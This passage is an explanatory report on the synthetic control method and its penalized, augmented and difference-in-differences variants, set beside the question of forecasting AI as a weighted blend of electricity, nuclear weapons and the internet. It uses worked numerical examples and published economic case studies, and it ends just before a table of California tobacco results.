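# Synthetic control and weighted blends of past technologies as a way to forecast AI

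## What does it mean to forecast a new case as a blend of old ones?

The synthetic control method is a statistical technique for studying a single case, usually a country or region, by comparing it with a weighted average of other cases. Researchers choose the weights so that the average closely resembles the case before some event, such as a new law or a war. They then use the average to estimate how the case would have developed without the event. Economists introduced the method in 2003 and have since used it to study minimum wages, immigration, gun laws and many other topics.

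These studies examine past events, but a forecaster could use the same arithmetic. If a new technology resembles electricity in some respects and the internet in others, its future might resemble a weighted average of what followed each. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural candidate for this method because it has no exact precedent and people already explain it by comparing it to older technologies.

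### Electricity, nuclear weapons, the internet

People often compare AI with electricity. Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, remarks that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the comparison "again". Its appeal rests on the economic idea of a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare electrification with the spread of computers, take these conditions from a 1995 definition by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, counts the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as other examples. He points out that most of the gains from electricity came in the industries that used the power, not in the industry that sold it, and he thinks AI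 could follow the same course. But he adds that earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine physical work, whereas AI increasingly replaces cognitive work.

People who worry about war and catastrophe tend to compare AI to nuclear weapons instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) accepts that AI is as general as electricity, but prefers a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because it brings out the stakes for national security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could cause harm on a large scale and are subject to rivalry between great powers. The differences are large too. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose digital technology that is hard to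 detect, and private companies do much of the development. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) adds that fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, while a released AI model spreads cheaply.

The internet fits better on that last point. Makrehchi places AI in a line of technologies that runs from personal computers to the internet to mobile phones. Along that line, costs kept falling and ordinary users gained access quickly, while a few large firms dominated production. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also group AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal". The internet looks like a poor guide, though, if AI turns out to be very dangerous. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests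 that internet-style governance may suit AI that poses minimal risks, while a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

Vermeer's answer is conditional, which seems appropriate. Which old case is the best guide depends on measurable features of the new one: how much harm it can do, what it costs, and whether it needs equipment that an inspector could find. This report uses "attributes" for the features a researcher uses to match a new case with old ones (economists usually say "predictors"). AI shares some, but not all, of its attributes with each of the three technologies.

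One response is to give up on precedents. The historian Adam Tooze comes close to this when he argues that historical analogies more often than not comfort people and to that degree mislead them (Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*). Another is to use several precedents at once. Makrehchi does this in words, comparing AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in the way it spreads. A numerical blend goes further by requiring someone to state how much each precedent counts.

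Forecasting with a blend also requires closer similarity between old and new cases than most writers on AI need from their precedents, because the forecaster carries numbers over from the old cases to the new one. Hatz finds that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ a lot, since it provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

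### Comparative case studies and the donor pool

Social scientists faced a version of this problem long before AI forecasters did. In a comparative case study, a researcher compares a place affected by some event with similar places that were not. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2020), a guide to the method by one of its inventors, gives two well-known examples. David Card compared unemployment in Miami, where a large number of Cuban migrants arrived in 1980, with the average of four other American cities. Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those in neighboring Pennsylvania.

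Abadie complains that researchers often justified choices like those four cities, or Pennsylvania, with informal remarks about how alike the places were. The same complaint applies to much of the writing on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the nuclear comparison because it stresses national security. That may be a good reason in an argument about national security, but it gives a forecaster no reason to expect AI to develop as nuclear technology did.

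Synthetic control replaces the informal choice with a calculation. The researcher starts with a target case, the one to estimate or forecast, and a donor pool, the full set of past or comparison cases that may enter the blend. Each case in the pool is a donor. The calculation gives every donor a weight, normally between zero and one, and the weights sum to one. Many donors get a weight of zero.

Three studies established the method:

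- Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, estimated that terrorism lowered economic output per head in the Basque Country by about 10 percentage points, relative to a blend of Catalonia (weight 0.85) and Madrid (0.15).
- Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimated that California's 1988 tobacco control program had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person by the year 2000.
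- Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, estimated the effect of the 1990 reunification of Germany on the West German economy.

The Basque study shows how a blend can match a case better than a simple average does. In the 1960s, before large-scale violence began, output per head was about $5,285 in the Basque Country, $5,271 in the blend of Catalonia and Madrid, and $3,633 in Spain as a whole. The blend was a worse match on industry, which made up 45 percent of Basque production and 38 percent of the blend's, because the Basque Country was the most industrial region in Spain and an average can never exceed its highest member. For the same reason, a blend of old technologies could not match a new one that is more extreme than all of them on some attribute.

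Calculating the weights reduces the researcher's discretion, but the researcher still chooses which cases belong in the donor pool and which attributes to match. With technologies, both choices are open to argument.

### One scale of weights

Abadie points out that the older kinds of comparison are special cases of the weighted average. Card and Krueger gave Pennsylvania a weight of one and every other state a weight of zero. Statisticians call it nearest-neighbor matching when a researcher picks the single donor whose attributes are closest to the target's. Card's study of Miami used an average of several cities, and the simplest average gives every donor the same weight. A fitted blend can fall anywhere between using a single donor and weighting all donors equally, because the researcher uses the attributes to set the weights.

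Suppose a new technology's price falls by 16 percent a year, and 68 percent of firms have some use for it. A forecaster wants to know what share of homes will have it after ten years, and has records for three older technologies.

| | Yearly fall in price | Firms with a use for it | Homes that have it after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | 16% | 68% | unknown |
| Donor A | 10% | 80% | 30% |
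| Donor B | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Donor C | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Nearest single match (A alone) | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Simple average of A, B and C | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Fitted blend (0.7 of A, 0.3 of B) | 16% | 68% | 45% |

Donor A is the closest to the new technology on both attributes, so the nearest match gives a forecast of 30 percent. The simple average comes close on price but badly understates how many firms have a use for the technology, mostly because it gives Donor C a third of the weight. Weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B are the only ones that reproduce both attributes exactly. Applying them to the last column gives a forecast of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45 percent.

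An exact match does not guarantee that 45 percent is correct. It is correct if the share of homes depends roughly linearly on the two attributes and nothing missing from the table matters much. But if a fast fall in price only helps once most firms have a use for the product, averaging A and B could give a figure far from the truth, and the nearest single match might do better.

In the table, the same weights match the attributes and produce the forecast, so a forecaster cannot use one precedent for risk and another for everyday use, the way Makrehchi does in words. If nuclear weapons get a weight of 0.2 because AI might cause great harm, they also determine a fifth of the forecast for how fast offices adopt AI. The outcome in the last column must also exist for every donor. The share of homes with a connection makes sense for electricity and the internet but not for nuclear weapons, so a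 forecaster has to find another outcome or leave nuclear weapons out.

### Counterfactuals and forecasts

A blend can serve two purposes. In the examples from Spain, California and Germany, it estimates a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the target case without the event under study. West Germany's actual income in 1995 is on record, but nobody can observe the income it would have had without reunification, so the researcher estimates it from the donor countries' recorded incomes that year. The gap between the actual figure and the blended one is the estimated effect of reunification. Abadie and his co-authors built the method for this purpose.

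Forecasting what AI will have done by 2035 is different because there is no actual figure yet to compare with the blend, so there is no gap to measure. The donors' 2035 figures don't exist yet either. The useful part of their record is from decades ago, when they were new.

To line the records up, a forecaster has to use event time, which counts years from a starting event in each case. If the clock for AI starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, then 2035 is year 13. If the clock for electricity starts with Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York in 1882, the matching year is 1895. The original studies did not need this step. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in a draft of the German study, assume that every country's data cover the same calendar years.

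Without a shared calendar, a blend no longer adjusts automatically for shocks that affect every case at once. A worldwide recession lowers incomes in Austria and Japan as well as in West Germany, so a blend of countries reflects it. In a blend of technologies in event time, a war or a depression in a donor's thirteenth year affects the forecast for 2035 whether or not anything similar is happening then, and the forecast leaves out anything peculiar to the 2030s.

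Choosing the starting event also takes judgment, and the nuclear comparison shows how much the choice can matter. Hendrycks and colleagues liken the present to 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the idea of a chain reaction. Several of the works that Hatz reviews look for lessons in the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Someone who takes ChatGPT as the counterpart of that first test would put AI in the early Cold War. These readings of the same analogy place AI at points spanning more than a decade of the nuclear timeline, and a forecaster would take quite different numbers from each.

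AI also has less history to check the fit against, only four years counting from 2022. For West Germany, the researchers had 30 years of data before reunification and could see whether the blend followed the country's actual income throughout. Even so, they ended the study in 2003 because they considered about a decade a reasonable limit on plausible prediction.

A forecaster has the advantage of being able to check a forecast for 2035 against what actually happens that year. Researchers can't check the estimate for West Germany this way, because there is no Germany that stayed divided to compare it with, so they have to judge it by indirect tests. Forecasters also don't need later outcomes to calculate the weights, so they can publish them beforehand to rule out adjusting the blend once the outcome is known.

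## How does the synthetic control method choose its weights, and when do they work?

To calculate donor weights, a researcher needs the outcome for the target and every donor over a run of years, plus attributes that help predict the outcome, which can include its own early values. Abadie adds that the event under study must not have changed the attributes, which is why researchers measure them beforehand, and that the figures must account for any differences in size between cases. No weighted average of Austria's and Switzerland's total output could equal West Germany's, but a weighted average of their output per person could come close. For the same reason, the share of homes with a product is a better measure for technologies than the number of units sold.

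### Minimizing the gaps

The researcher looks for the donor weights that make this sum as small as possible:

v₁(T₁ − B₁)² + v₂(T₂ − B₂)² + … + vₖ(Tₖ − Bₖ)²

T₁ is the target's value on the first attribute, B₁ is the blend's value, and v₁ sets how much that attribute counts. The sum runs over all k attributes. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap adds more to the sum than several small ones with the same total. The weights must still be zero or positive and sum to one. Once the researcher has fixed the v's, finding the weights is a routine calculation.

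The v's are harder to choose. Income in dollars varies by thousands while inflation varies by a few points, so with equal v's a modest gap in income would outweigh everything else. The simplest fix is to divide by each attribute's variance, which puts them all on one scale but treats them as equally useful for prediction. In the Basque and California studies, the researchers chose the v's whose blend best tracked the target's actual outcomes before the event.

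The German study used a stricter procedure, which Abadie sets out in steps:

1. Split the years before the event into a training period and a later validation period. For West Germany these were 1971–1980 and 1981–1990.
2. Take a candidate set of v's and calculate donor weights from the attributes in the training period.
3. Measure how far that blend misses the target's actual outcomes in the validation period.
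4. Try other candidates, and keep a set of v's with a small error.
5. With those v's, calculate the final donor weights from the attributes in the later period.

Each candidate therefore has to predict outcomes from years that were not used to calculate its donor weights. Abadie describes the procedure as a heuristic. It is useful only if the blend tracks outcomes in the validation years and also closely matches the attributes.

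### West Germany

The German study had 16 donors, all members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and six attributes. The calculation gave Austria a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09. The other eleven countries got zero.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Blend | Austria alone | Simple average of 16 donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
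| Output per head ($) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 13,669 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 59.8 |
| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

Austria is the closest single match, but it was poorer than West Germany and traded far more. The simple average is also poorer than West Germany and has much less schooling. The blend comes very close on everything except inflation, which was unusually low in West Germany.

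The dollar figures are in current prices, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. The 2015 article labeled them as 2002 dollars. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) corrected the label in *Erratum* and noted that the change affects how to read the results but not whether the analysis is valid.

Most of the improvement over using Austria alone comes from the first few countries added. *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025) lists the best blend of each size. Adding the United States, with a weight of 0.24 to Austria's 0.76, lowers trade openness from 74.6 to 61.5 and raises output per head to $15,581. Adding Japan and Switzerland raises output per head to $15,801. The Netherlands, the fifth country, mainly improves the match on schooling.

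The only income figure in this list is the average for 1981–1990, yet the blend follows West German income back to 1960. Abadie's explanation is that incomes in OECD countries move closely together, so a blend that matches the level in one decade tends to match the path in the others. Technologies may not move together as closely. Two products can reach the same share of homes in their tenth year by very different routes, so a forecaster who matched only that figure could not count on matching the other years.

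### The contrast with regression

Many economists would use linear regression for this job. Abadie shows that a regression estimate is also a weighted sum of the donors' outcomes, with weights that sum to one, but those weights can be negative. In the German case, regression gives positive weights to Austria (0.26), Japan (0.19), the Netherlands (0.14) and the United States (0.13), and negative weights to Greece (−0.09), Portugal (−0.08), Italy (−0.05) and Spain (−0.01). Greece's weight means that every extra $100 of Greek income lowers the estimate for West Germany by $9, which is hard to make sense of.

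In exchange, regression matches every attribute perfectly, including inflation. It does so even when the donors look nothing like the target, because giving some donors negative weights lets the sum go beyond the range of an ordinary average. The perfect match hides this extrapolation, whereas the blend's gap on inflation, 3.5 percent against 2.6, is visible in the table.

A perfect match to the early periods can also predict worse than an imperfect one. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) compares the standard blend with unrestricted regression on simulated data with 19 donors and 15 early periods. In the run it shows, the standard blend had a typical error of 0.23 in the early periods and 0.33 afterward. Regression had no error in the early periods but 0.54 afterward, because its unrestricted weights had fitted the noise. Someone using regression to forecast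 a technology unlike any of its donors would get a perfect match and no warning that anything was wrong.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of the donors is the set of all the attribute profiles that a weighted average of them can reproduce. With two attributes, each donor can be drawn as a point on paper, and the hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points.

The invented technology from the earlier example (16 and 68 percent) lies exactly on the line between Donor A (10 and 80 percent) and Donor B (30 and 40 percent). Now suppose that its price falls by 40 percent a year, faster than any donor's. The point has moved outside the band, and the best available blend is the nearest point on the edge. But "nearest" depends on how much each attribute counts:

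| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Blend's yearly fall in price | Blend's firms with a use for it | Forecast share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes count equally | 0.46 | 0.54 | 20.8% | 58.4% | 57% |
| Price counts four times as much | 0.10 | 0.90 | 28% | 44% | 75% |

The choice of v's made no difference for the original technology, because a perfect match stays perfect whatever the v's are, but for the new one, changing them moves the forecast by 18 points. Neither blend is close to the target, since one is far off on price and the other is off on both attributes.

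The same geometry explains why few donors get any weight. When the target lies outside the hull, the nearest point is on the surface, normally on a flat face or an edge, and only the donors at its corners contribute. Abadie notes that there are then at most as many contributing donors as attributes. In the West Germany example, there were six attributes and five donors with weight. So if a blend for AI drew on three old technologies out of twenty, that might be due more to the length of the attribute list than to history.

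A blend of few donors is easier to check, since an expert on Austria, for example, can say whether anything odd happened there in the 1990s. As the list of attributes grows, targets lie outside the hull more often, because the donors have to surround the target in every direction at once. If the target falls inside, infinitely many blends may match it exactly, including some made from donors that individually look nothing like it, so the researcher needs another rule to pick one.

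### How much the attributes count

Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, work out exactly which blends a researcher can reach by varying the v's. When the target lies outside the hull, the blend must lie on a facet of the hull that faces the target, whatever positive values the v's take. In the California tobacco study, which had 38 donor states and seven attributes, only 25 states are corners of such facets, so the other 13 would get zero weight under any choice of positive v's.

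This matters because the usual search for the v's is unreliable. If the software sets one of them to zero, that attribute drops out, and many more blends can tie for the best match. The search may then settle on a blend that matches the target on only one attribute. Klößner et al., in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, found a related problem with the German study. Its results changed when they used different software or listed the variables in a different order, because more than one set of v's did equally well. The main estimate barely changed, but several robustness checks changed substantially.

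Abadie and Shang replace the search with a procedure that goes through the facets and their edges and is certain to find the best blend. For California it takes less than a second and nearly reproduces the published weights (Utah moves from 0.334 to 0.335). The results also show that researchers can learn little from the v's about what drives smoking, because infinitely many sets of v's fit the same donor weights. Four of the seven attributes get zero importance, including income and cigarette sales in 1988, the last year before the program took effect. But if combinations of attributes are also allowed to count, all seven can have positive importance without changing the donor weights.

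The German weights are less stable. Abadie and Shang solved the problem exactly in two ways, first using a separate v for each attribute, as in the original study, and then allowing combinations as well.

| Donor | Published weights | Exact, separate attributes | Exact, with combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| United States | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Japan | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
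| Switzerland | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 0.09 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Australia | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The estimated effect is similar whichever column one uses. Reunification lowered West German output per head by an average of $1,391 a year over 1991–2003 with the first exact blend and $1,582 with the second. Klößner et al. found that the original result depended heavily on the United States, so it is somewhat reassuring that a blend without the United States gives a similar answer.

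The weights are less reliable than the estimate. Austria's 42 percent weight doesn't measure how closely West Germany resembled Austria. The estimate is more reliable because rich countries had similar growth paths, so swapping Norway for the United States doesn't change the average much. If the donors were electricity and the internet, a comparable shift in weights could change the forecast a great deal.

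### Traits that nobody measured

No list of attributes is complete. West Germany had skills, institutions and trading ties that the six figures in the table do not capture. The formal case for the method rests on a model of how such hidden traits affect the outcome, called a linear factor model:

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Yⱼₜ is the outcome that case j would have in year t without the event. The first term, δₜ, is a trend that all cases share. Zⱼ stands for the measured attributes and μⱼ for the hidden traits. Their effects, θₜ and λₜ, can change from year to year. The last term, εⱼₜ, is a temporary shock to a single case. For example, μ might be a country's dependence on imported oil and λ the effect of the oil price. Dependence on imported oil would then matter little in most years and a lot in 1974.

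A blend that matched the target on both Z and μ would give the right answer on average. Nobody can match the hidden traits, μ, directly, but they affect past outcomes. For example, if the blend depended much less on oil than West Germany did, the two income paths would have separated each time the oil price jumped. They could have stayed together for 30 years only if passing shocks had repeatedly cancelled the difference, which is very unlikely. A long and closely tracked history is therefore the main evidence that the hidden traits match.

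In their 2010 study, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller turned this reasoning into a limit on the method's bias. The limit gets tighter as the early history gets longer, and looser with larger passing shocks, more donors and more hidden traits. It assumes that the blend matches the target's attributes and early outcomes exactly. Abadie warns against taking it to mean that more data will fix every problem. If the match is poor, even a hundred years of history will not remove the bias. A very long record can also include a period when the target was a different sort of place, in which case the recent years should count for more.

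### Short histories and large donor pools

When the weights are fitted to a single early year, almost any set of donors can match it. If 10 percent of homes have the new product, an equal blend of one donor at 5 percent and another at 15 percent matches exactly, whatever those donors are. Such accidental matches become rarer with each additional year but more common with each additional donor, because each donor gives the calculation another set of random fluctuations to combine. Fitting those fluctuations instead of the underlying traits is called overfitting.

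Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida simulated this with data in which exactly one donor shared the target's hidden trait, so the correct weights were 1 on that donor and 0 on all others.

| Early periods | Donors | Match in early periods | Weight on the right donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | Good | About 1 |
| 4 | 19 | Perfect | 0.79 |
| 20 | 199 | Better than with 19 donors | 0.53 |
| 4 | 199 | Perfect | 0 |

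These figures come from single runs and would vary if repeated, but the pattern follows from the theory. In the last row, the blend matched the early history perfectly without using the one donor that mattered, and its later predictions were far off. When there are many donors to choose from, a close match over four periods is almost no evidence that the blend will predict well.

Someone forecasting AI from four years of data is in a similar position. Monthly figures would add data points but cover the same four years. If there has been no recession since 2022, monthly data can't show whether AI responds to one differently from its donors.

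Other simulations by Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida suggest two ways to improve the predictions. The first is to discard donors. When they kept only the 50, 20 or 10 of 199 donors closest to the target, the match in the early periods got worse but the later predictions got noticeably better. The second is to measure more of the traits that drive the outcome. With 1,000 donors, four early periods and five such traits, the errors shrank substantially as they moved the traits one by one from hidden to measured. For a new technology, then, well-chosen attributes have to make up for much of the long history that was available for West Germany, and the forecaster has to know which attributes those are.

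The method also weights donors more accurately when their paths differ a lot. In simulations with the same large amount of noise, the right donor got less than half the weight when outcomes stayed near a stable level, but nearly all of it when they wandered widely. Technologies differ greatly over 50 years, but in their first few years most of them are small and growing, so they are hard to tell apart.

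### When to use the method

Abadie lists several conditions, most of which would apply to any comparative case study. The first is a suitable set of donors. No donor should have gone through a similar event, so the California study left out states that had started large tobacco-control programs or sharply raised cigarette taxes. Researchers should also drop donors that suffered large shocks that would not have hit the target. Each remaining donor should resemble the target, because averaging very different cases can mislead even when the average matches the target (interpolation bias).

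These rules leave room for judgment, which can bias the result. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the German study excluded countries that did badly in the 1990s. Excluding them would make the blend grow faster after 1990 and exaggerate the cost of reunification.

Francis also objects to the measure of income. Converting incomes to constant prices requires choosing a reference year, and the choice affects countries' measured incomes relative to one another. Francis repeated the study with each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a statistically significant effect, even at a lenient threshold (p below 0.10). Abadie and colleagues have since recalculated the weights with inflation removed and found almost no change. This does not answer the objection, because they adjusted every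 country by the same American price index, which cannot alter how countries compare within a year. The German example still illustrates the method well, but these objections make the size of the effect, and perhaps its significance, less certain.

The event must also not affect the donors. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands make up 62 percent of the blend, and all three border Germany. If reunification drew German spending and investment away from them and toward the East, their incomes fell too, and the study understates the damage. Dropping these neighbors would avoid the problem, but they are good donors because they share the region's ups and downs.

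The method also assumes that people did not act on the event before it happened. If firms expect a new tax, they may change their behavior a year early, and the "before" data will already contain part of the effect. Abadie's remedy is to move the starting date back to before anyone could have anticipated the event. This sacrifices little accuracy, because the method doesn't assume that the effect is constant over time. With the starting date for German reunification moved back to 1980, the blend still tracked West German income through the 1980s, and a gap still opened around 1990.

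An effect also has to be large compared with the outcome's ordinary fluctuations, or nobody will be able to distinguish it from noise.

Finally, the target must lie in or near the donors' convex hull. Failing to match one attribute, such as West German inflation, is tolerable if the blend tracks the outcome in years that weren't used to calculate the weights. The problem is more serious when the target's outcome is more extreme than any donor's. Matching growth rates instead of levels sometimes helps, and statisticians have devised other fixes. When no combination of donors comes close, Abadie advises against using the standard method.

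## What do the penalized, augmented and other variants repair?

Abadie's advice would rule out the standard method for many targets. In *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020) observe that researchers who get a poor match often fall back on ordinary regression and accept its negative weights. Their variant is a compromise between the standard method and regression. Other variants address blends that match the target well but consist of donors that look nothing like it.

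### A cost for distant donors

A student thesis by Engelbrektson (2021), *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it*, gives a simple example of a perfect match that predicts badly. The outcome is the square of a single attribute. The target's attribute is 2, so its outcome is 4. Two donors have attributes of 1 and 3, so their outcomes are 1 and 9. Weighting the donors equally matches the target's attribute exactly but predicts an outcome of 5.

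Random noise can hide the error. In a second version of the example, chance shocks move the target's outcome to 5 and the donors' outcomes to 2 and 8. The half-and-half blend now matches both the target's attribute and its outcome, so a researcher checking the early record would see nothing wrong.

The penalized synthetic control of Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, adds a cost for using donors that are far from the target. Leaving out the v's for simplicity, the researcher minimizes

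(T₁ − B₁)² + … + (Tₖ − Bₖ)² + c(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

The first part is the usual gap between the target and the blend. In the second part, wⱼ is the weight on donor j, dⱼ is that donor's squared distance from the target, and c sets the size of the penalty. Two donors on opposite sides of the target can offset each other in the first part, but each still adds to the second.

The invented technology from the earlier examples (its price falls 16 percent a year, and 68 percent of firms have a use for it) shows what the penalty does. Donor A is fairly close to it, and Donor B is much further away.

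| Penalty (c) | Weight on A | Weight on B | Blend's yearly fall in price | Blend's firms with a use for it | Forecast share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16% | 68% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14% | 72% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12% | 76% | 35% |
| 1.5 or more | 1 | 0 | 10% | 80% | 30% |

With no penalty, the method produces the standard blend, and with a large penalty it produces the nearest single match. With a moderate penalty, the forecaster accepts a worse match on the attributes to rely less on Donor B.

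The penalty also settles ties between blends that match the target exactly, since even a tiny penalty will normally select the one with the closest donors. Suppose Engelbrektson's first example had a third donor with an attribute of 2.2 and an outcome of 4.84. Putting five-sixths of the weight on this donor and one-sixth on the donor at 1 also matches the target exactly, and it predicts 4.2, much closer to the true 4. Under the standard method, this blend only ties with the one that predicts 5. Too large a penalty, however, would put all the weight on the new donor and predict 4.84, which is less accurate than 4.2.

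The forecaster still has to choose c. One approach, which Ben-Michael and colleagues credit to Nikolay Doudchenko and Guido Imbens for a related problem, is to treat each donor in turn as the target and choose the value of c that best predicts the donors' later outcomes. This suits technologies well because the later history of electricity or the telephone is already on record. It assumes that the penalty that works best for old technologies also works for the new one.

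### Averaging the blend with the nearest match

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Trade Off Biases*, take a more direct route. They calculate the standard blend and the nearest match separately, then average the two results:

m × (outcome of the nearest match) + (1 − m) × (outcome of the blend)

The nearest match can be one donor or the average of several close ones. In the example above, an m of one-third gives a forecast of 40 percent, as does a penalty of 0.5. With more donors, the two methods can give different forecasts.

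To choose m, the researcher repeatedly forecasts the target's own past:

1. Take the data up to some early year and find both the nearest match and the blend.
2. Use each of them to predict the target's outcome in the next year, and record the errors.
3. Move forward one year and repeat, stopping at the event under study.
4. Choose the m that would have made the squared errors of the average as small as possible.

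Forecasters call this rolling-origin cross-validation. The last step needs only a short formula. For example, if the blend had been 1 point too high in every test and the nearest match 3 points too low, the errors would cancel at m = 0.25. The forecast for the invented technology would then be 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 45, or about 41 percent.

Kellogg and colleagues tested the method on the Spanish data from the original Basque study, first on regions other than the Basque Country, where the correct estimate is zero. It did better there than the standard blend, the nearest match or the penalized version. They argue that this is because some regions suit matching and others suit blending, and the average can adapt to either. In one simulated case based on Asturias, the standard blend used three regions with very different output per head and gave no weight to two regions whose early paths had stayed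 close to that of Asturias.

For the Basque Country itself, the average gave a larger economic cost of conflict than the other three methods. Nobody can check that figure directly, but the results for the other regions are a reason to take it seriously. The penalized version usually gave the same answer as the standard blend on these data.

Both variants guard against averaging unlike donors, but neither helps much when every donor differs greatly from the target in the same direction. In that case, moving from the blend toward the nearest match makes the mismatch worse.

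### Correcting the leftover mismatch

Augmented synthetic control is for targets that no blend can match. The researcher calculates the standard blend first, then uses a regression to estimate how much the remaining mismatch matters:

forecast = Σ wⱼYⱼ + [r(T) − Σ wⱼr(j)]

The first term is the blend's outcome. In the brackets, r(T) and r(j) are the outcomes that a regression fitted on the donors predicts for the target and for donor j. If the regression predicts the same outcome for the target as for the blend, the brackets equal zero and the standard estimate doesn't change. If it predicts 4 points more for the target, the researcher adds 4 points to the blend's outcome.

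This can produce an impossible forecast, as it does in the earlier example of a technology outside the convex hull. With both attributes counting equally, the best blend fell short by 19.2 points on price fall and 9.6 points on firms, and forecast that 57 percent of homes would have the product. A linear regression through the three donors adds 2.75 points to the forecast for each extra point of price fall and 0.125 for each extra point of firms. The correction is therefore 2.75 × 19.2 + 0.125 × 9.6, or 54 points, which raises the forecast to 111 percent. The implied weights are 0.5 on Donor A, 1.3 on Donor B and −0.8 on Donor C.

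For this reason, Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. If the penalty halved both coefficients in the example, the correction would be 27 points and the forecast 84 percent. They prove that the ridge version amounts to choosing weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

(squared mismatch with the target) ÷ p + (squared distance from the standard weights)

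The weights must still sum to one but may be negative. A large p keeps them close to the standard blend, while a small p allows more extrapolation to improve the match. If the standard blend already matches the target exactly, the weights don't change. Ridge regression without the blend can give donors negative weights even when positive ones would match just as well.

The paper's main application is to Kansas, where Governor Sam Brownback signed a large income-tax cut in 2012 and argued that it would increase business activity. The state's economy then did worse than its neighbors', but it also suffered a drought and a decline in its aerospace industry. Comparing Kansas with the standard blend of other states gives an estimate that the tax cut lowered output per head by about 3 percent. But the blend was also 2 to 4 percent too high in 2004 and 2005, long before the cut, which makes the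 3 percent estimate hard to trust.

Adding the ridge correction improved the match, especially in the mid-2000s. Ben-Michael and colleagues also ran two versions that used further attributes, such as wages and employment. All the estimates were negative, though the evidence that the effect lasted to the end of the period was weaker. When they pretended the tax cut had happened in 2009, 2010 or 2011, the version with further attributes found effects near zero, as it should.

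The correction needed little extrapolation. The augmented version gave the six states in the standard blend about the same weights as the standard blend did, and only Louisiana received a meaningful negative weight. Ridge regression alone gave many states negative weights.

In simulations modeled on the state data, the ridge correction removed more than 75 percent of the standard method's bias in one setting and over 90 percent in another. The gains were smaller when the data were much noisier. These averages include many runs with a poor match, in which Abadie would not have used the standard method. The correction helped less when the standard match was good. In those cases, too small a penalty made the overall error larger than with no correction, because the correction then fitted noise.

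### Weighting years as well as donors

Sometimes a blend rises and falls with the target but at a different level. The standard method treats this as a poor match, but an older method, difference-in-differences, allows for it. Its estimate is the target's change from before the event to after it, minus the donors' average change over the same period. This works if the target and the donors would have followed parallel paths without the event.

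Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two methods. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Difference In Differences*, choose donor weights that make the blend's early path parallel to the target's, with any constant gap between them. A penalty spreads the weight over more donors than in the standard method. They also put weights on the early years. To find these, they look for a weighted average of each donor's early years that differs from its later average by about the same constant for every donor. The estimated effect is

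(target's later average − target's weighted early average) − Σ wⱼ(donor j's later average − donor j's weighted early average)

Arkhangelsky and colleagues applied this to California's tobacco program, using 38 donor states and data from the 19 years before the program and the 12 years after it began. The effects below are average changes in cigarette packs sold per person per year.

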